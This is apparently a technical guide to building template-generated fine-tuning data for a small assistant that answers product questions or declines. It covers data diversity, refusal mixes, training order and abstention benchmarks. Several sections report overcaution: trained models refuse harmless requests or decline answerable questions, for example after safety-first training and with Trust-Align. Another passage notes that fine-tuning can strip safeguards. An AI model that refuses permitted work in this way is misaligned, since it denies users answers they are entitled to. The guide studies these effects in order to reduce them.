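$N$ is the average distance from a text in the dataset to its nearest neighbour in the reference set. $W$ is the smallest average distance that the dataset's texts would have to move to match the whole reference set, and $\kappa$ is the average distance between two texts drawn at random from the reference set.

Suppose half of customers' questions are about weight and half are about warranties, the two kinds are a distance of 1 apart, and every template question is about weight. Each template question matches a real one, so $N$ is 0 and fidelity is a perfect 1. But half of the template questions would have to move a distance of 1 to match the mix of questions customers ask, so $W$ is 0.5. Since $\kappa$ is also 0.5, diversity is $e^{-1}$, about 0.37.

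The researchers tested the scores on seven sets of synthetic maths problems, each about as large as the 7,400 training problems in GSM8K. For each set, GPT-4.1 wrote variations on a share of the original problems, ranging from 0.1% to 10%. The narrowest set had about seven originals with 999 variations each, and the broadest had about 740 with nine each. This resembles the choice between a few templates with many fills each and many templates with few fills each, although language models wrote the problems and solutions.

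They then trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on each set. Accuracy correlated strongly with the diversity score (0.973) but had no statistically significant correlation with fidelity. The seven sets differed by design in their number of original problems, though, so counting those problems might have predicted accuracy about as well. The equivalent count for a template-generated set is the number of templates.

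Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested how the diversity of model-written training data affects models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one task, a language model wrote questions about long stories, and the researchers reduced diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. In their main experiment, the loss on human-written test questions fell as the training questions became more varied. Twenty different questions are therefore probably more useful than twenty paraphrases of one. In a follow-up with training sets of different sizes, however, the 124-million-parameter model did worse as variety increased, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined.

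In their other task, completing five-sentence stories, some of the generated training data was more varied than the human-written data but produced worse models. The researchers attribute this to differences between the generated and human-written stories, including length. A template writer could make the same mistake by adding elaborate questions for variety that no customer would ask.

One measure of variety is the proportion of five-word sequences that are distinct. On template data, the count should use the slot names instead of the words that fill them. Otherwise, a longer list of product names will make the language look more varied.

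Builders who reword templates with a language model can use several models instead of one. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on responses from itself, from four models including itself, or from people. They then measured the perplexity of the trained model's output under the original Llama, where higher perplexity means less predictable text. The original model's own output scored 1.30. Training on its own responses lowered this to 1.26, training on responses from four models raised it to 1.38, and training on human responses raised it to 2.68. Using four models therefore prevented the drop in perplexity, but the output was still far more predictable than after training on human responses. Because the single source was also the model being trained, the comparison does not separate the effect of using more sources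 from the effect of a model learning from its own output.

A corpus score should not be the only basis for choosing a dataset. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that models had generated without a prompt. Two of the sets were almost equally predictable to the Qwen model, but training on its own text improved its reasoning, while training on text from a Llama model had no effect or made it worse. Similarity to the test questions did not predict the gains either. This setting differs greatly from template data, but the results are a good reason to use corpus scores for finding problems, and to choose between datasets by training a model on each.

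### The share of refusals

A small share of safety examples can be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions, then fine-tuned models including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mix, made the models much safer with little loss of general ability. Adding more made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, even though safety examples made up at most about 9% of the mix. LLaMA had no prior safety training, so a current instruction-tuned model may need fewer examples.

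The evidence is much less clear on what share of the training examples should teach abstention. Refusals made up about 5% of the training examples for the Pleias models and 80% for CRaFT. Wang and colleagues made 25% of the maths problems unanswerable in their reinforcement-learning study, which rewarded models for saying "I don't know". None of these projects isolates the effect of the share, so a builder has to test several values.

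Refusals can make up less than half of the examples without unbalancing the wording, as long as their share is the same for every wording. If 20% of all examples are refusals, then 20% of the examples from each question template should be refusals, and $p_0$ in the word test should be 0.2.

Abstentions and safety refusals also affect each other. Son and colleagues trained models on harmless requests from FalseReject that sound alarming. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model then declined 32% of ordinary trivia questions, up from 17%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 40%, up from 25%. Training on CRaFT's abstentions made both models refuse harmful requests more often.

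This may be because the models' internal activity changes in similar directions between answerable and unanswerable requests and between harmless and harmful ones. The researchers measured a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 between the two changes at the layer where they were most alike. A builder who adds safety examples should therefore measure abstention again, even if the abstention examples have not changed.

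### General instruction data

General instruction data is meant to preserve the skills that template examples don't exercise. Among HypoTermInstruct's 800 runs, those that included invented terms used a mix of about 87% general data, and general knowledge barely changed. But MSafeTemp's mix also included general data, and its models still lost maths ability during SFT, and DPO restored little of it, so the amount of general data isn't the only factor.

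Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning on general instruction data can also remove a model's safeguards, whether people or models wrote the responses. A product assistant trained without any harmful requests may therefore start complying with them, so a builder should test for this even if the assistant's subject seems harmless.

Real customer questions are worth including in the mix wherever they are available. When Zhu and colleagues replaced just 10% of their human-written examples with generated ones, the test loss rose. They got better results by adding generated questions to a set of only 2,204 human-written questions about stories, but the 1-billion-parameter model got worse when generated data reached about 80% of the mix. Adding generated examples to the story-completion data made the models worse. None of these studies varies the share of general data alongside template-generated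 refusals.

### The number of examples, and one recipe at two sizes

Erfanian and colleagues applied the same recipe to code models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models fill gaps in computer programs but often invent functions or variables that don't exist. The training set had about 100,000 gaps in real code, with the original code as the response. The table gives the percentage of gaps filled exactly as in the original.

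| Test | 3 billion: before | 3 billion: after | 7 billion: before | 7 billion: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps where models tend to invent names | 45.9 | 58.7 | 42.9 | 61.7 |
| Single-line gaps in Python | 52.4 | 51.8 | 40.2 | 57.3 |
| Multi-line gaps in Python | 27.1 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 22.9 |

Large models also wrote plausible but wrong completions for each gap, which gave the paper its title. These supervised runs did not train on the wrong completions, so the gains came from the real code. Some of the gain came from learning when to stop, since cutting the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's output to the right number of lines would have raised its first score from 42.9% to 48.8%.

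The 3-billion-parameter model lost 16 points on multi-line gaps, while the larger one gained 7. The researchers suggest that the smaller model learned from the short training responses to keep every completion short. Template responses are usually short too, so a builder who reuses a training recipe on a smaller model should check that the model can still write long answers.

The 7-billion-parameter model also needed more than 20,000 examples to improve on its original score of 42.9% on the first test. It scored 18.7% after training on 5,000 examples, 26.9% after 20,000, and 61.7% after either 50,000 or 100,000. Not every model needs that many, since 20,000 examples raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 45.9% to 53.2%.

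These runs also don't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because larger sets also got more updates. Each run went through its data once, with 32 examples per update, so the smallest set gave about 156 updates and the largest about 3,100. The smaller sets might have done better with more passes.

A more varied training set gave better results even with the same number of examples. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.9% on the Python part of the first test after training on 16,000 Python examples, and 20.6% after training on 16,000 examples from five other programming languages.

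Preference training did not reliably help. After training with DPO instead of SFT, on pairs that marked the real code as better than the invented version, the larger model scored 24.2% on the first test, partly because it often wrote past the end of the gap. ORPO, another method that uses such pairs, reached 62.4%.

A builder can also generate data in rounds instead of all at once. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions in each round and asked a larger model to write similar ones. Choosing questions where the trained model was least certain of its own answers gave better results than a single batch of the same total size. The trained models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were maths and logic puzzles.

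Template builders can adapt this by measuring the model's uncertainty on each template after a first run, then writing new templates like those with the highest uncertainty. They should first check those templates for bad wording, which can also make a model uncertain.

### The order of training

Son and colleagues also tested whether the order of training matters. They trained models on CRaFT's knowledge refusals and FalseReject one after the other, in both orders, and on the two sets shuffled together. In the table, MMLU measures general knowledge, GSM8K measures maths, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless requests refused.

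| Model | Training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA: correct | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 26.4 |
| | Knowledge only | 65.5 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 59.6 |
| | Safety only | 57.4 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 12.4 |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 57.5 | 15.2 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 74.8 |
| | Shuffled together | 55.4 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 16.0 |
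| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | None | 69.0 | 62.6 | 45.3 | 35.3 |
| | Knowledge only | 70.8 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 54.8 |
| | Safety only | 67.5 | 71.1 | 39.5 | 20.4 |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 70.5 | 70.1 | 44.8 | 18.2 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 61.5 | 60.2 | 41.1 | 65.8 |
| | Shuffled together | 64.3 | 61.6 | 40.3 | 22.4 |

Training on safety first damaged general ability, especially in Llama, while training on knowledge first largely preserved it. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern, losing about 11 points on MMLU when trained on safety first and under two when trained on knowledge first.

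The last stage of training seems to matter more than whether safety comes first. Llama refused 60% and 75% of harmless requests when training ended with CRaFT, but only 12% and 15% when it ended with FalseReject, and Qwen's results are similar. CRaFT's examples are mostly refusals, whereas FalseReject's responses give useful answers. The researchers suggest that starting with safety makes the model less willing to respond at all, but that doesn't fit the safety-only results, where both models refused fewer harmless requests than before.

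"Knowledge before safety" may therefore not hold as a general rule. If the safety data contained only refusals, ending with it might cause the over-refusal that FalseReject reduced. It is probably safer to end with the data that best balances answers and refusals, and to compare this order with the shuffled set.

Within a single training run, a model can also learn to decline sooner than it learns to answer correctly. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, its rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 of 140 steps. Its accuracy barely changed during those steps and climbed only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off. By the end, wrong answers had fallen from 61.5% to 26.9%, and correct answers had risen from 36.5% to 43.3%.

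Supervised fine-tuning may not follow the same curve, but there too a fixed refusal is easier to learn than a varied set of answers. If a builder stops training as soon as the refusal rate looks right, the model may have learned little besides refusing. The builder can check for this by saving the model at several points during training and measuring correct answers and refusals at each.

### A small sweep

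No study isolates the effect of the share of refusals or of general data for pure template data, so the builder has to compare a few mixes directly. A reasonable start is to try refusal shares of 10%, 25% and 50% within the template examples, each with general data making up either half or four fifths of the whole set. If each run took half an hour, as it did for the 2-billion-parameter astronomy model, the six runs would take about three hours. Every run should have the same number of updates so that differences in the amount of training don't affect the comparison.

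The builder should also repeat one of the mixes twice with different random seeds. If its scores vary by three points, a two-point lead for another mix is weak evidence that the other mix is better. The builder can then train on the best mix two more times, once with double the number of template wordings and once with the general data first.

Running the sweep on a smaller model saves money, but the result may not carry over to a larger one. On multi-line gaps, the code recipe helped the model with 7 billion parameters but harmed the one with 3 billion.

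## Testing the trained model on questions the generator did not write

Setting aside a random tenth of the records before training is the easiest way to test a model trained on template data, but a high score shows little more than that the model can handle new products in wordings it was trained on. Each of the 72 wordings occurs 200 times in the 14,400 prompts, so for any of the 1,440 test questions, about 180 records with the same wording remain in the training set, with other products in the slots.

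### Question splits and query splits

Researchers met this problem years ago in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that the data was usually split by question. A question about which states border Texas could be in the training set and the same question about Massachusetts in the test set, although the correct queries differ only in the state's name.

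A deliberately limited system, built to show how much such a test can miss, picks a query template from the training set and fills its slots with words from the question. It can never write a query with a new structure, yet it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets.

They proposed a query split instead. A program replaces the names and values in each query with variables, groups the queries that are now identical, and assigns each group, with all its questions, to either training or testing. The limited system is bound to fail on this split, and the leading systems of 2018 also performed poorly on it.

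Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also found that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions, which a program generated and people then reworded, but its queries follow only 488 patterns, and one pattern covers more than half of the queries. ATIS, a set of users' questions about flights, has only 5,280 questions but 751 patterns.

How much the program replaces with variables also matters. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) replaces table and column names as well as values, so queries with the same structure can't end up on both sides of the split. A lantern builder needs the same rule, because "What is the weight of the Tarn 40?" and "What is the warranty of the Tarn 40?" come from one template, and holding out only the weight questions would test almost nothing new.

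### The ladder of tests

A builder can test the model on questions that differ more and more from the training data.

| Test | What changes | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| New fills | Product names and values | The model has not just memorised the training facts |
| Held-out templates | The question's wording | It does not need the exact sentences from training |
| Rewordings | The wording, by someone other than the template writer | It does not depend on the template writer's habits |
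| Refusal instruction removed | The system instruction | It declines without being told to |
| Human-written questions | The wording and the things people ask about | It can cope with customers |
| New domain | The subject and the format of the passage | Its habit extends beyond product sheets |

To hold out a template, the builder has to remove it and all its rewordings from every category that uses it. Holding out one template in six leaves 60 wordings for training and 12 for testing. With 200 fills each, the 12 wordings make 2,400 test questions, but the model tends to get questions from the same template right or wrong together. If it handles ten wordings and fails on two, it scores 83%, and its true success rate on wordings of this kind could be from about 55% to 95%. The builder can narrow that range by training six models, each with a different sixth of the templates held out, so that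 every wording is tested once.

The person who wrote the training templates usually wrote the held-out ones too, with the same habits of phrasing. Rewordings should therefore come from a colleague or from a language model that did not reword the training data, and someone has to check that each one still has the same correct response. A useful test is to run the model on both the original and the reworded questions and count how often it switches between answering and declining.

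Removing the refusal instruction matters less to an operator who controls the prompt, but it can reduce accuracy on unanswerable questions to zero, as it did in the reinforcement-learning study by Wang and colleagues. The builder should also test the untrained model with the instruction. Otherwise, an effect of the instruction alone may be attributed to the training.

Human-written questions can cause a steep drop in scores, as they did in the grid experiments. A new domain can expose a different kind of failure, such as the wrong refusals of StrategyQA questions after RSRR. Text-to-SQL researchers test for this with a database split, which the survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes as keeping the test databases out of training.

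The builder should report a separate score for each test. If 80% of a test set consists of new fills, a model can score 80% overall while failing every other question. *TrustSQL* (2024) supports separate scoring by including questions with query structures that appear in training, questions with structures that do not, and infeasible questions.

### Three measures

Each test needs three measures:

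- The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model says that it lacks the answer.
- The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that it tries to answer.
- Accuracy on attempts is the share of those attempts that are right.

A model that declines every question has a perfect correct abstention rate, but its attempt rate is zero and its accuracy on attempts is undefined. Multiplying the attempt rate by the accuracy on attempts gives the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. A model that attempts 50% of them and is right on 90% of its attempts answers 45% correctly. This is worse than attempting every question and getting 60% right, unless wrong answers are harmful.

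### DeclineCraft

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) use these measures on questions about the video game Minecraft. They let models search only the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions are about things documented on pages created after that date, and the 700 answerable ones come from pages the models could search. A language model wrote the questions, another checked them, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand.

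One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the earlier pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, correctly replied that the pages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion and no access to the wiki, invented a value of 8. Qwen 3, with 32 billion, said copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points.

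The Qwen response is a premise denial, which the benchmark does not count as a correct abstention. Counting premise denials would raise the average correct abstention rate with one round of search from 56.4% to 70.2% across 40 combinations of model and setting. Command A would rise only from 69.7% to 72.0%, while the Qwen 3.5 family would rise from 35.1% to 73.9% and overtake it. A company that keeps adding products should also count premise denials separately, because its customers will ask about lanterns that are on sale in the shop but missing from the sheets.

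Before training, a builder can check how small models already perform on this benchmark. With "thinking" switched on, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Attempt rate | Correct abstention | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 92.1% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 97.3% | 50.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 99.1% | 35.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion, thinking | 98.4% | 63.4% | 70.4% |
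| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion, thinking | 99.9% | 15.6% | 78.6% |

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention, so a small model is not necessarily bad at declining to answer.

Thinking helped the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model here, but its effect varied. When models had no access to the wiki, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 and raised it in none. In those tests, thinking changed 372 answers from abstentions to premise denials and only 51 the other way. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests questions about changed facts without any search. Thakur and colleagues note that it also found less abstention after models were fine-tuned for reasoning.

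The DeclineCraft questions passed a version of the check recommended for training data. The researchers removed the names of items in the game, then trained a classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions by phrasing alone. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Trust-Align: more abstention, fewer answers

Thakur and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align uses preference optimisation to train a model to answer only from supplied documents. Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. The table compares both models with the Qwen 2.5 models they started from. The Qwen models' attempt rates and Abstain-R1's accuracy on attempted questions are calculated from the other reported figures.

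| Model | Attempt rate | Correct abstention | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 97.6% | 35.7% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align, 3 billion | 43.6% | 89.3% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-R1, 3 billion | 73.1% | 87.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 95.7% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align, 7 billion | 42.7% | 89.7% | 57.4% |

The smaller Trust-Align model's rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model also declined more than half of the questions it should have answered, so correct abstention alone overstates the improvement.

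Part of the rise in correct abstention comes from better telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. If the untrained 3-billion-parameter model declined at random until it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, its correct abstention rate would reach about 71%, and Trust-Align's rate is 18 points higher. The untrained model scored 43% on the questions that Trust-Align declined and about 57% on the ones it attempted, so Trust-Align also tended to decline harder questions. Trust-Align scored only 52% on the questions it attempted, so it seems to have lost some accuracy as well.

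The comparison is not entirely fair to Trust-Align, because the benchmark also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align's training discourages. This probably explains only a small part of the missing attempts. For 91% of the answerable questions, the search returned the passage the question was written from, so a model that relied strictly on the documents could still have attempted those questions.

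Abstain-R1 shows why the untrained model needs to be tested with the same prompt as the trained one. Giving Abstain-R1's prompt template to the untrained 3-billion-parameter model raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%, with an attempt rate of 75.9%. The prompt alone therefore accounts for 40 of the 52 points by which Abstain-R1 beat the untrained model.

### How costly does a wrong answer have to be?

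Whether Trust-Align is an improvement depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs $k$. Let $c$ and $w$ be the shares of answerable questions that the model gets right and wrong, $f$ the share of unanswerable questions on which it fails to abstain, and $u$ the share of all questions that are unanswerable. The average value of a response is

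$$V = (1-u)(c - kw) - ukf$$

The untrained 3-billion-parameter model got 49.1% of answerable questions right, so it has $c = 0.491$, $w = 0.485$ and $f = 0.643$. Trust-Align has $c = 0.227$, $w = 0.209$ and $f = 0.107$. Setting their values equal gives the cost at which Trust-Align becomes the better choice:

$$k = \frac{0.264\,(1-u)}{0.276\,(1-u) + 0.536\,u}$$

With DeclineCraft's mix, where $u$ is 0.3, the threshold is about 0.52, so Trust-Align is better if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. If only one question in ten is unanswerable, the threshold rises to 0.79. The calculation treats partly correct answers as half right and half wrong because the benchmark gave them half a point.

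A trained model also needs to beat one that always declines, which has a value of exactly 0. With 30% unanswerable questions, Trust-Align falls below 0 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.89, so it beats both the untrained model and the one that always declines only when the penalty is between 0.52 and 0.89. Abstain-R1 beats Trust-Align throughout that range and stays above 0 until the penalty reaches 1.34.

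The range is narrow because these models get nearly half their attempts wrong. Looking up a line on a product sheet is much easier. A model that attempted every answerable question, got 95% right and abstained on 90% of the unanswerable ones would be worth using unless a wrong answer did more than about ten times as much harm as a right one did good.

Thakur and colleagues also combine the attempt and abstention rates into a score called balanced F1. The untrained model scores about 75 by their formula and Trust-Align about 57, but a model that never declines scores 67. The formula builds in an assumption about how much each kind of error matters, so a builder should work that out directly for their own application.

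### Declining for the right reason

The three measures don't record whether the model gave the right reason for declining. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests this. It starts with natural questions that leading models could answer, then uses language models to damage the question or passage by following one of 176 editing instructions. The edits fall into six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions.

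Each edit is also mild, medium or strong. A mild edit leaves the question answerable, so refusing is too cautious. After a medium or strong edit, the model must refuse and give the right category of refusal. For example, if a passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, the model must refuse because of a contradiction, and saying that the figure is missing counts as wrong.

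Several language models wrote the edits, and they kept an edit only if all of them approved it. On the single-passage test, models approved 91.0% of their own edits on average and 82.1% of other models' edits, which is a reason not to let one model both write and approve a test. An expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage test and 88.3% of a sample from the test with several documents.

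Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on single passages, 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals on damaged passages, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions that remained answerable. These were leading models in 2024 and 2025 and are far larger than the models discussed here. The study covered more than 30 models, some as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and concluded that training could improve selective refusal but that larger size and longer reasoning did not.

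For the lantern assistant, the equivalent test is to compare the response with its row in the category table.

Muhamed and colleagues also argue for generating new test questions every time, so that models can't memorise them. They prove that with $m$ fresh questions, the chance that the measured score differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

By this formula, 738 questions are enough to estimate the true score to within five points with 95% confidence. But the true score means the average over questions that the generator could produce. A lantern generator can easily write 738 new questions, but all of them will use the same 72 wordings.

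### When the passage is wrong

Deleting evidence is only one way to make a passage inadequate. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters without further training. The models received natural questions with the right passages, a mix of right passages and distractors, only distractors, or a passage in which a program had swapped the right answer for a wrong one. One swap changed the name of a song's singer but left the rest of her biography intact.

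When the passages lacked the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain in such cases, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When a passage contained a swapped answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name. The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with the right passages |
|---|---|---|
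| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reasoning first about whether the passages suffice | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstaining if the model's own memory disagrees | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstaining if a passage contradicts the model's memory, as judged by another model | 14.0% | 54.7% |

An instruction to abstain makes the model check whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and a passage with a false answer does contain enough. Comparing the passage with what the model learned in training catches more of the swapped answers but also rejects many correct ones, because small models retain so few facts. Without passages, these three models answered only 12.0% of the affected questions correctly.

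A builder has to decide whether answering from a misleading passage is a failure. Setiawan counts every such answer as a mistake. In the tests used for CANOE, it is a success, and training on swapped entities is meant to encourage it. A company whose assistant answers only from product sheets should check the sheets for misprints itself and not expect a small model to notice them.

The near-perfect abstention on missing evidence is more surprising, since untrained models of a similar size were much less reliable in Rajapakse and de Rijke's experiments. Setiawan may have got this result by forcing every response into a fixed format with a field that had to contain either "answer" or "abstain". A builder can test an untrained model in this format in an afternoon. If the model already declines reliably, training only has to teach it to answer the fifth of well-supported questions that it leaves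 unanswered.

### Why generated tests are too easy

DeclineCraft and *RefusalBench* both rely on language models to write or edit their questions, as will most tests that a small team can afford. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) studied how this affects a test by having GPT-4 Turbo make new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on reasoning with quantities). They refined the prompts over several rounds and discarded invalid questions.

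The generated questions looked good. Researchers who compared them with the originals, without knowing which were which, often preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely. But they were easier. On DROP, the score of every model tested rose by between 16 and 24 points. On CondaQA, the order of the models changed as well:

| Model | CondaQA: human-written | CondaQA: generated |
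|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o came last on the human questions and first on the generated ones. Some of this may be chance, since the generated sets had only a few hundred questions in total. Even so, a builder who compared two training mixes on a generated test might choose the wrong one. Failing a generated test is still more informative than passing one.

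Gill and colleagues think that human writers add variety that isn't specified in any guideline. Templates are more regular than anything GPT-4 Turbo writes, so a template-generated test is probably even easier than one written by that model.

The remedy is a modest set of questions from people who have never seen the templates. Two of the datasets that Finegan-Dollak et al. compared suggest a way to collect them, since their questions came from colleagues who knew what type of information each database held but not how it was organised. People who know that the assistant answers questions about lanterns but haven't seen a product sheet will unintentionally ask some unanswerable questions, of kinds that a deletion rule would not produce.

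Two people should then label each question against the sheet and discuss any disagreements. With 150 unanswerable questions, a correct abstention rate of 90% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The builder should hold out half of the questions until the training mix is final, because any mix chosen using the other half will fit that half slightly too well.
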